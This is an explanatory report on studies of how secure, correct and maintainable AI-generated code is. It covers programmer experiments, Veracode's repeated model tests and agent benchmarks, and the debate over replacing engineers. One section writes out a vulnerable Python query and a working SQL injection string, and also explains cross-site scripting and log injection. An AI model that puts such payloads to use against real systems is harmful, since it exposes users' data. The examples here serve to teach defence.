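# Security and code-quality research on the reliability of AI-generated code

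## The argument about engineers and the meaning of reliable code

AI coding tools use large language models to write and change source code. An AI coding assistant suggests code to a programmer, who decides what to keep. A coding agent writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. Assistants such as GitHub Copilot had reached millions of programmers by 2023, and agents such as Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, have since taken over much of the work of writing code. Security researchers and companies that measure code quality have studied how often the resulting code is insecure, repetitive or hard to maintain. People now cite their findings in a dispute over whether companies can soon replace their software engineers with AI.

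The case against doing so quickly has four steps:

1. Code written by or with AI contains more flaws than code from skilled engineers, or flaws that cost more to repair.
2. Finding and repairing those flaws takes skilled engineers.
3. Neither of these facts will change soon.
4. A company that replaces its engineers quickly will therefore ship unsafe software, or spend more on repairs than it saves on salaries.

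The argument can hold even if AI-generated code is no worse per line than human code. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the rate of flaws per line stayed the same, there would be eight times as many flaws to find.

### Who makes the argument, and who expects rapid automation

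Bill Harding, chief executive of the code-analytics company GitClear, bases his part of the argument on cost. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), he describes AI tools that write new code for every request when they could have reused what the project already has, so a team ends up with five slightly different versions of the same routine. He also complains that AI-written code tends to suppress errors it should report. Maintainers must later work out which of these error-handling precautions guard against real problems.

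Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security-scanning company Veracode, says in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) that AI-generated code should be treated like any unreviewed code: "scan it, fix it, and never ship it ...". He opposes restricting access to advanced models. Both men's statements supply premises for the conclusion about jobs, though neither man draws it in them, and each sells a product that those premises make more attractive.

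The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend most clearly the conclusion that AI won't replace software engineers, but they reach it by a different argument. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone will not be enough to automate the outer two. They reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI passes some threshold of ability, though they allow that individual engineers may have a rough time even if overall demand stays healthy. Their argument doesn't depend on AI code being bad, so it would still hold if models began to write flawless code, whereas the argument from Harding's and Wysopal's premises would fail. Studies of flaws can therefore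 settle only part of the dispute.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, is the most quoted person on the other side. Fortune (2026) reported his forecast in February that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year. He gave a fuller and milder view in a later interview, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said that coding is solved for the fairly small and simple codebases he works on, but not yet for the large, complicated ones that customers such as NASA maintain. He expects some companies to need fewer engineers and others many more. He also predicts that there will be a hundred times as many "engineers" as today, counting everyone who writes code or directs agents to write it.

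Favaro and Clark attack the premise about quality more directly. They report that many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, and that the company expects it to be better within the year. These are opinions from inside a company that sells the tool, and Favaro and Clark say the staff do not all agree. They offer stronger evidence on who must do the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. The company retrospectively analyzed bugs that human engineers had let through and that had caused incidents on the claude.ai website, and found that this reviewer would have stopped only about one in three.

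For now, people still do most of the checking, and it slows them down. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not carry through fully to finished software or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, also report that human attention is now the bottleneck on what the company's agents can deliver. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers look more for judgment and less for implementation skill. A shortage of reviewers can therefore protect experienced engineers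 while doing little for beginners.

A team can also clear its review queue by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments on them had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate where AI had a part in the code, and to 46% where the researchers detected no AI. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from a group of AI users the paper calls "fleet operators" got a formal review from another human. So the claim that flaws need skilled engineers may be true even if no one pays to employ them.

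### Correct, secure and maintainable

"Reliable" covers at least three properties. Code is correct if it does what was asked, secure if it resists attack, and maintainable if other people can change it easily. Favaro and Clark define good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on; they don't list security separately. Veracode measures security and also reports a near-perfect score for "syntax". That score means the code compiles, but a program can compile and still compute the wrong answer.

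A short example in the language Python separates correctness from security. This function looks up customers by name in a database:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

For the name Ada it returns the customers called Ada, as it should. But it builds the database command by joining strings, so the database cannot tell the programmer's text from the visitor's. Suppose a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` into the name field. The command becomes:

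```sql
SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is always true, and the function hands over every customer's email address. This is SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text typed by a user as a command. The opening that permits it is a vulnerability: a flaw that an attacker can use. The repair is small:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
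    query = "SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a parameter. The database receives the command and the name separately and treats the name as data, whatever characters it holds. A test that tries Ada, Grace and Alan passes both versions. (A test that tries O'Brien would expose the first one, because the apostrophe ends the string early and the database rejects the command. Many vulnerabilities give no such hint.)

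Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a similar mistake in which a web page displays text from one visitor without neutralising it, and another visitor's browser runs that text as a program. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) lists the theft of user sessions and the delivery of malware as common results. In log injection, untrusted text forges or corrupts entries in a program's log. For example, an attacker can mislead later investigators by typing a line break followed by a plausible record of an administrator logging in.

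Researchers usually look for such flaws with static analysis, which automatically inspects source code without running it. A scanner can follow `name` from the visitor's input to the database call, flag code that joins it into the query string, and accept code that passes it as a parameter. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and these errors carry over into the results of studies that rely on them.

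Maintainability rarely fails all at once, so researchers measure proxies for it. In a report for GitClear, Harding and Kloster (2024) used code churn, the share of lines that programmers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. High churn may mean that code went in half-finished, or only that a team works in small, quick steps. Another proxy is code duplication, which GitClear in 2026 counted as repeated blocks of five or more consecutive meaningful lines. Duplication makes bugs harder to fix, because someone who finds a bug in one copy has to hunt for the others. Researchers also track refactoring, which means reorganising existing code without changing what it does, often so that several parts of a program can share it.

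Technical debt commonly means the future work a team creates by choosing a quick solution over one that is easier to maintain. Ward Cunningham, the programmer who coined the metaphor, meant something narrower. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares shipping first-time code to borrowing: a little debt speeds development if a prompt rewrite repays it, and time spent on not-quite-right code is the interest. In the 2009 video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham objected that bloggers had taken this as a licence to write code poorly and fix it later. He had meant code that reflects the team's best understanding at the time, which the team then refactors as it learns more. Usage has widened since, and Martin Fowler's article *Technical Debt* mentions regular debates over which kinds of mess qualify.

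The older sense of technical debt raises a more specific question about AI than the wider one. In Cunningham's metaphor, a team borrows to gain experience and repays the loan by putting what it has learned back into the program. If an agent wrote the code and nobody read it closely, the team may owe interest without having learned anything it could use to repay the loan.

### How much code AI writes

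Published estimates of the share of code generated by AI range from under 1% to over 80%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* estimates that AI generates roughly half of committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. Its summary gives no source or method for the number, and Veracode's press release doesn't mention that the figure covers only those organisations. GitClear counts a quarter of commits as AI-assisted. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and it counts once whether it alters one line or ten thousand.

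Both numbers could be true of the same project. If 25 of 100 commits are AI-assisted, and each is three times as long as each of the others, those 25 contain as many lines as the other 75, which is half of the code.

The share of code written by AI also varies by company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never reach the product.

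Surveys cover more companies but depend on memory. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July to estimate how their previous month's code was written. On average they attributed 47% of it to agents alone, 38% to themselves with AI help and 27% to themselves unaided. The total exceeds 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. When the figures are scaled to total 100%, agents wrote about 42% of the code and AI had some part in about 76%, so the AI share depends heavily on whether "AI code" includes code that a person wrote with help. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* also relies on developers' own estimates, from more than 500 organisations, but covers merged code. Its average for early 2026 was 27.4%, up from 22% the quarter before.

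Researchers who search public code for traces of AI get much lower figures. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source packages and found explicit AI markers in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. The analyst firm RedMonk had found under 1% in fifteen large projects during the first half of 2026. Most of the gap between the two studies came from the choice of projects. Changing the sample moved the rate by three percentage points, while adding more kinds of marker moved it by about half a point.

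Such counts are lower bounds, because many tools leave no mark. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to October 2025. A search for the tool's account name, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 3.3% of these commits.

A classifier that recognises AI-written code by its style works even when the code isn't labelled as AI-written, but its results go out of date. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions by US contributors on the code-hosting site GitHub. An earlier version, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), put the share at 30.1% in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code to the public. A reasonable reading of the mid-2026 figures is that AI writes between a quarter and a half of new code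 at companies that use these tools, with AI developers and Google well above that range.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have looked for flaws in AI-generated code in three ways. In one, they give programmers a task, let some of them use an AI assistant, and compare the results. The best-known experiment of this kind took place at Stanford University in 2022. Such experiments can isolate the effect of the tool, but they use small tasks and models that soon go out of date.

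Tests of models working alone, such as Veracode's, give the model a coding task and scan the code it returns. Researchers can easily repeat these tests on each new release. The tests leave out the programmer, the reviewer and the agent's own testing, all of which may affect the code between the model's first answer and the finished product.

Records of real software projects show which code teams kept and which they reworked over years of work under ordinary deadlines. GitClear's 2026 analysis covers 623 million code changes. It is hard to tell from such records whether AI caused a difference in the code, because teams that rely on AI may differ from other teams in ways that also affect their code.

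## Experiments with programmers

Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI assistant by randomly choosing which programmers get to use it. This spreads strong and weak programmers roughly evenly across the two groups, so if one group's code is less secure by more than chance would plausibly explain, the assistant is the likely cause. But programmers are hard to recruit and their code is slow to grade, so most of these experiments are small.

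### The Stanford experiment

In the Stanford experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited students from two large American universities and professionals from four companies. They randomly gave about two thirds of them an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, a since-retired OpenAI model that continued whatever text or code the user typed. After some people failed a screening question or quit, 33 participants with the assistant and 14 without it remained. Both groups could search the web. About 85% of the participants were students, and six of the seven who weren't were in the assisted group.

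Participants had up to two hours for six tasks. Perry and colleagues later discarded one task because its wording was too vague. Two of the researchers graded the remaining answers by hand, and a third joined them to settle disagreements.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% (7 of 33) | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Sign a message with a cryptographic key (Python) | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (3 of 14) |
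| Open files only inside a permitted folder (Python) | 12% (4 of 33) | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% (12 of 33) | 50% (7 of 14) |
| Turn 7000000 into "7,000,000" (C) | 21% (7 of 33) | 14% (2 of 14) |

On the Python and JavaScript tasks, the assisted group wrote less secure code, though it often worked. For signing, the assistant tended to pick libraries with an unsafe source of random numbers, even where a library's documentation warned that it was insecure. One participant received such code with an import statement missing, used the error messages to work out which library to import, wrote some tests, and submitted the answer when they passed. For the file task, the assistant's code typically checked only that a path began with "/safedir". A path such as `/safedir/../private` passes that check but leads outside the folder. For the database task, the assistant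 often built the command by joining strings, which permits SQL injection.

The C task was inconclusive. The assistant kept replying in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. None of the seven secure answers from the assisted group did what the task asked. They left out the commas, printed the number instead of returning it, or didn't work. Assisted participants also made significantly more integer-overflow mistakes, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it.

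### How far the numbers carry

The paper's abstract says that the assisted group wrote "significantly less secure code". Significance is judged by the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Several single-task comparisons meet that standard. On encryption, 17 of the 33 assisted participants gave insecure answers, compared with 2 of the 14 others (p = 0.017). On signing, the difference in secure answers has p = 0.039, but only one assisted participant and three of the others gave secure answers. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better than the paper's chi-squared test, gives about 0.07.

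The paper gives two different figures for SQL injection in the control group. In the text, 36% of the assisted group (12 of 33) wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of the control group (1 of 14), with p = 0.041. The table of results puts the control group's figure at 21% (3 of 14). The table is probably right, because with only one insecure answer the control group's percentages would add up to about 86%. A chi-squared test using 1 of 14 reproduces the published p-value, but using 3 of 14 gives about 0.32, which is no evidence of a difference.

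Perry and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to estimate the assistant's effect while controlling for whether participants were students, whether they had taken a security class and how long they had been programming. Pooled over the five tasks, the coefficient for having the assistant is −0.63 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to an odds ratio of 0.53. This means the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. Someone with an even chance of writing secure code unaided would have a chance of about 35% with it. The p-value is 0.056, just short of significance. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to no reduction.

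Running a separate regression for each task increases the chance of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Perry and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and compares the smallest of five with a threshold of 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on. The assistant's effect was not significant on any task after the correction, though encryption came closest, with p = 0.018.

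With 14 people in the control group, a real effect of this size would often not be statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence that this assistant was harmful on these tasks, but it provides little information about how much harm it did.

### Confidence and trust

The Stanford experiment worries people partly because, on every task, the assisted group rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. If that holds generally, an assistant makes programmers less likely to review code that needs it. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating for "I think I solved this task securely" was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. The second average comes from only two people, so the pattern across tasks deserves more weight than this difference.

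Among participants who used the assistant, those who trusted it more tended to write less secure code. On the file task, average trust was 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones. The gap looks slightly wider on the signing task (3.53 against 1.0), but only one assisted participant gave a secure answer there. Participants without security experience also copied more of the assistant's outputs. On the database task, they copied 25%, compared with 7% for participants with such experience. Only about 1% of all prompts mentioned security.

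Perry and colleagues also measured how far each submitted answer was from the assistant's nearest output, and found that 87% of the secure answers had required significant edits. Careful editing may have made the assistant's code safe, but an answer that a knowledgeable participant wrote from scratch would also be far from anything the assistant produced. The researchers randomised access to the assistant, not trust or editing, so these patterns may only reflect how well participants knew the subject. Under either explanation, secure answers seem to have depended on what the programmer knew.

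### Experiments that found little or no harm

An earlier experiment at New York University, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), had a more reassuring result. The researchers gave students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small memory errors can create serious vulnerabilities. They randomly divided 105 volunteers into two groups and gave one group suggestions from a smaller OpenAI model, code-cushman-001. Only 58 participants, 29 in each group, produced code for analysis, and losing nearly half of the volunteers after assignment makes it less certain that the groups were alike. Automatic scanners raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws, so three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the code without knowing which group it came from.

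Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out that assisted code had over 10% more severe flaws per line, rather than whether the groups differed. Medical researchers use this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, for side effects. The researchers could rule it out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group averaged fewer severe flaws per line in both cases. They acknowledge that the 10% margin is a judgment.

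The gap between the groups depends on whether severe flaws are counted per function or in total. Assisted students averaged 2.21 per function, against 2.09 in the control group. But they wrote longer programs and finished more functions that compiled, 204 against 139. Those functions contained 451 severe flaws, over 50% more than the control group's 290.

In the assisted group's programs, 63% of the flaws were in code that people had typed themselves. They had typed about the same share of the code overall, so the assistant's code was roughly as prone to flaws as theirs. When a participant was the first to mishandle an item's name in memory, the assistant often repeated the bug in its later suggestions.

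The programming language may explain the difference from the Stanford result. Unassisted students already averaged two severe flaws per function in C, which left the assistant less room to make things worse. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task. Asare and colleagues ran another C experiment with 25 students and professionals, in which access to GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure code on the harder of two problems and made no difference on the easier one.

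That summary of Asare's work comes from *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a larger study in Python. The team hired programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and assigned them to use no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. They asked everyone to build a small web application with user accounts and a list of links, and to pay attention to security. Two researchers checked each working program for five kinds of flaw. Average scores out of five were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

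The differences are not significant (p = 0.077), but they are in the opposite direction from Stanford's. SQL injection was possible in 21% of the programs written without AI, 7% of those written with free Gemini and 14% of those written with the paid version. Passwords were stored insecurely in 40% of programs written without AI and about 19% of those written with it. Well over 90% of programs in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of their 189 participants after assigning them to groups, mostly or wholly for using the wrong tools, which may have made the groups less comparable.

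The paper's results on experience are relevant to the claim that finding flaws takes skilled engineers. Participants with more years of programming wrote more secure code. In the paper's regression table, a difference of one standard deviation, about five years, was associated with 23% higher odds of passing a security check. Previous training or work in security did not help significantly, and participants who reported it scored slightly lower than those who didn't. Researchers can't assign years of experience at random, so the 23% may partly reflect other differences between junior and senior programmers.

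*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes the findings of such studies as "fragmented" and dependent on study design. The Stanford experiment is therefore weak evidence that assistants generally make programmers' code less secure. The later Gemini study makes such a general effect less likely for newer tools, though even its best group passed fewer than half of the security checks on average.

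### Whether other programmers can read and change the code

GitHub, which sells Copilot, published a randomised trial of code quality in 2024. It recruited 243 programmers with at least five years of Python experience and asked them to build part of a web server for restaurant reviews. Of the 202 who submitted valid code, 104 had Copilot and 98 had no AI. The Copilot group was 53% more likely to pass all ten tests of whether the code worked, a figure that GitHub revised after discovering an invalid submission.

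Programmers who had passed all ten tests then reviewed the code without knowing how it had been written. They found one "code error" per 18.2 lines with Copilot and one per 16.0 lines without it. These errors were readability problems, such as unclear names, missing documentation or repeated code, and did not include bugs. Reviewers also rated the Copilot code 2.5% to 4.2% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness. These gains are statistically significant but small, and the trial did not measure security. GitHub reports that each submission had at least ten reviewers, but the 1,293 reviews it reports would be enough for at most 129 of the 202 submissions.

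Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* reported that the Romanian developer Dan Cîmpianu criticized the trial soon after it appeared. He argued that the task was simplistic, that Copilot's training material probably covered it well, and that the reviews weren't rigorous enough. His point about the task severely limits what the 53% figure shows, because an assistant should do best on the sort of program found in thousands of tutorials. It does less to explain why reviewers who didn't know which code was written with Copilot slightly preferred it.

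*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard code is to change, which reviewers' ratings can only predict. It had 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistants make code harder to maintain, the participants who received AI-assisted solutions should have taken longer or produced worse code than those who received the others.

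Borg and colleagues found no significant differences between programmers who took over code written with AI and those who took over code written without it. They compared completion time, test coverage, the programmers' own sense of productivity, and CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as a program accumulates known signs of poor structure. A separate Bayesian analysis suggested that any benefit was small and very uncertain. AI users in the first phase had finished with a median time saving of 31%, so on this task working faster did not visibly make the next programmer's job harder.

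This is the best experimental evidence against Bill Harding's complaint that AI-written code burdens whoever maintains it, but the study could have missed a modest burden. Participants in the first phase followed their own preference about using AI, so the two sets of solutions came from different kinds of programmer, and the researchers had to adjust for skill in Java. CodeHealth was an average over the whole application, which dilutes the effect of one new feature. Many participants took breaks, so their completion times were largely their own estimates. Borg also works for CodeScene, the company that sells the CodeHealth measure. Above all, the code changed hands only once, whereas Harding's five versions of the same routine would build up over dozens of changes.

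Other workplace trials provide less evidence about quality. Borg and colleagues describe a trial with about 100 participants at ANZ Bank, in which Copilot users finished 42% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. The largest trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, found a 26% increase in completed tasks per week but measured quality only by how often the software built successfully. That rate fell at Accenture, but the combined results from the three companies showed no difference.

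### From assistants to agents

None of these experiments gave programmers a coding agent. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, just before agents became widespread, and call for controlled experiments with agents. Two studies from 2026 also tested assistants. Jost and colleagues used Gemini, and *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* used Copilot with hired Java programmers. An agent might do better than the Stanford assistant because it can run its code, read the errors and try again. But its users also have far more code to check at once, and they may check less of it if they trust the agent as readily as some Stanford participants trusted their assistant.

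The experiments also compare programmers with and without AI help. Only Sandoval and colleagues included a version of the case in which a company replaces its engineers with AI. They had OpenAI's models write 30 complete shopping-list programs, accepting whatever compiled, and audited five by hand. The five averaged 2.02 severe flaws per compiling function, almost the same as the unassisted students' 2.09.

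## Security tests of models working alone

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios prone to known vulnerabilities. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

Veracode runs the most widely quoted test of this kind. Its *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) announced the first results, in which models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases. The company has since repeated the test on newer models, most recently in October 2026.

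### How Veracode's test works

Each task in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) is a single function with part of its body missing. A comment describes what the missing code should do, and the model writes that code. In the sample task, the comment describes a query for every column of a users table where the ID matches the one provided. A model can build the query by joining strings, which permits SQL injection, or pass the ID as a parameter, which prevents it.

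The 80 tasks target four flaws: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection, and weak cryptography (encryption methods that attackers can break). Each flaw has five tasks in each of four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and C#). Veracode runs its own static-analysis scanner on every answer that compiles. The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the scanner does not find the targeted flaw.

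Veracode deliberately left security out of its prompts, because programmers usually ask for a function and don't always notice that the request has security implications. The company doesn't test whether the code works, so a model could pass a database task without running the query. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that this was extremely rare.

### Four flat rounds and a rise

The averages below come from the first report and its update, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) and the October 2026 results. The October 2025 figure is the mean of the 20 scores Veracode published.

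| Round | Average security pass rate | Models behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | More than 100 |
| October 2025 | 57% | 20 recent models |
| March 2026 | About 55% | All models so far, more than 150 |
| July 2026 | 56% | 11 recent models |
| October 2026 | 62% | 18 recent models |

The average score hardly changed for a year, while models became much better at most other programming work. Veracode suggested the training data was responsible. Public code contains both safe and unsafe ways of doing the same job, usually unlabeled, so models learn to use either. Java has the lowest score, about 30%, perhaps because so much public Java code predates modern security practice.

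The individual scores suggest that AI companies can improve these results. In October 2025, the ten OpenAI models on the list averaged 61%, and the ten from Anthropic, Google, Qwen and xAI averaged 52%. OpenAI's gains came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5 Mini 72%, but GPT-5-chat, which answers without that step, scored 52%. A gap of up to 20 points between models from the same company and generation suggests that public training data alone does not determine the scores.

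In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Veracode (2026) called this a record that broke "the previous high of 68%", which GPT-5.5 scored in July. But Veracode (2025) had described GPT-5 Mini's 72% as the highest to date, and Veracode's summary of the July 2026 results also lists 72% as the previous year's top score. The record therefore rose by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task in a test of 80.

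### Why the October figures don't seem to add up

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the October results for each flaw with those from July:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Each flaw accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so the mean of these four figures should be close to the headline figure. But the mean is 50.4%, about one point higher than in July, while the headline figure rose six points to 62%. Vonk confirmed that the 18 models' scores average 62.1%, but could not reconcile them with the results by flaw. He also pointed out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from the change in models.

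The most likely explanation is that the headline figure and the results by flaw cover different models. In the July report, the averages for each flaw accompany graphs of models going back to 2023. Those averages had a mean of 49.3%, although the 11 new models averaged 56.3%. If the October results by flaw also pool every model Veracode has tested, 18 new ones could barely change them. If there were 160 earlier models with a mean of 49.3%, for example, adding 18 with a mean of 62.1% would raise the pooled mean to 50.6%, close to the 50.4% that Vonk calculated.

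The same assumptions allow an estimate of how the new models did on each flaw. They would have to average around 40% on cross-site scripting to lift the pooled rate from 15.4% to 18%. They would average only about 14% on log injection, and about 94% each on SQL injection and weak cryptography. These estimates are rough because they depend on rounded figures and on how many earlier models are in the pool. If they are near the truth, current models avoid cross-site scripting far more often than the 18% suggests, and almost all of their failures are in cross-site scripting and log injection.

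### Safe functions and the path of the data

A programmer can avoid SQL injection without knowing anything about the rest of the program, because passing a value to a query as a parameter is safe whether the value came from a stranger or from the programmer's own settings file. The same goes for cryptography, where a strong algorithm is always the right choice. To avoid either flaw, a model only has to learn to prefer one familiar pattern to another.

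Log injection is harder to avoid. Whether this function is safe depends on code that isn't in it:

```python
def record_login(name):
    log.info("Login by " + name)
```

`record_login` is harmless unless some part of the program passes it a name as a visitor typed it, without removing line breaks. An attacker can then forge log entries. To rule this out, a programmer has to trace every caller and the source of each name, which might be a database row that another part of the program saved months earlier.

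Cross-site scripting raises the same problem, but many web frameworks now neutralise text automatically before displaying it, so a model can often avoid the flaw by using the framework normally. Vonk says this is why scores for cross-site scripting have started to rise while those for log injection haven't.

Veracode's test cannot support its claim that the weakness is an "architectural limitation" that more training data won't solve. In the 2025 report, Veracode acknowledged that the tasks include no context beyond the individual function, so models cannot tell which variables hold text from users. The low scores therefore show that models rarely clean data as a precaution when they can't see where it came from, which a coding agent can check by opening the other files.

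### Does AI put a vulnerability in 45% of its code?

People often read Veracode's result as a statement about AI-generated code in general. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) reports that the New York University, Stanford and Veracode studies found a known vulnerability in 40% to 45% of the code AI assistants generate. The Stanford experiment did not measure this share, and the rate of secure answers in its AI-assisted group varied widely from task to task. In *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, Constantin (2026) presented Veracode's pass rate alongside the claim that AI writes half of all code. Veracode encourages this general reading by writing that the failure rate "now applies to half a codebase".

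Veracode's 44% failure rate doesn't apply to code in general, because Veracode chose every task for its security risk. Most functions in a program never query a database, encrypt anything, write to a log or display a visitor's text. If one function in 20 did, and models got 44% of those wrong, about 2% of all functions would contain one of these flaws. The one in 20 is invented for illustration, but the failure rate for a whole codebase depends on the share of such functions as much as on how often models get them wrong. The mix of tasks also affects the average. In October, the pooled pass rate would have been about 86% with only the SQL and cryptography tasks, and about 15% with only the tasks that involved writing to a log or displaying a visitor's text.

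Veracode has not reported how human programmers do on its 80 tasks, so the results can't show that AI is worse than the engineers it might replace. In the nearest comparison, an experiment by Jost and colleagues, freelancers working without AI passed only about 36% of the security checks. Their task was different and much larger, so this figure can't be compared directly with Veracode's.

The scanner also introduces some error. It follows data between functions but does not account for the order in which statements run or which branch of a condition the program takes. It could therefore flag a function that rejects any name containing a line break before writing to the log. Veracode says it did not review the results by hand because it picked flaws that its scanner detects very accurately. Veracode also sells the scanner, and its July 2026 press release recommends several of its products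 as the remedy.

A flaw in 2% of functions would still be serious, because a large program has thousands of functions and an attacker may need only one flaw. The test is good evidence that a model without security instructions often chooses an unsafe option when one is available. A company that ships code from such a model needs a way to catch the flaws.

### Coding agents in real projects

SusVibes, an academic benchmark, more closely resembles the work of a software engineer. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 186 requests for new features in 100 real software projects. The agent can read the whole project, and each request involves one of 79 types of weakness, compared with four in Veracode's tests. Separate tests check whether the feature works and whether it is secure. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the agent program SWE-Agent, produced correct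 and secure solutions for 11.8% of the tasks. Of the agent solutions that worked, 79.3% were insecure.

Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard on an earlier version of SusVibes, and Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, published these scores in June:

| Agent and model | Working | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
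| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |

Dividing the secure scores by the working scores shows that 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's working solutions were also secure, compared with 28% of the leader's. Opus 4.8 scored six points higher on security in Cursor than in Claude Code, so the agent program matters too. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 59.8% for working solutions and 19.0% for secure ones, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). These scores predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, the joint leaders of Veracode's October round.

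Agents can read the rest of the project, so missing context doesn't excuse these results as it does some of Veracode's. But SusVibes is a severe test because its tasks come from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects, where the original programmers' own code would have failed. An agent that passes a quarter of the tasks has avoided a quarter of those programmers' mistakes, and its score doesn't measure how often it makes mistakes where people did not.

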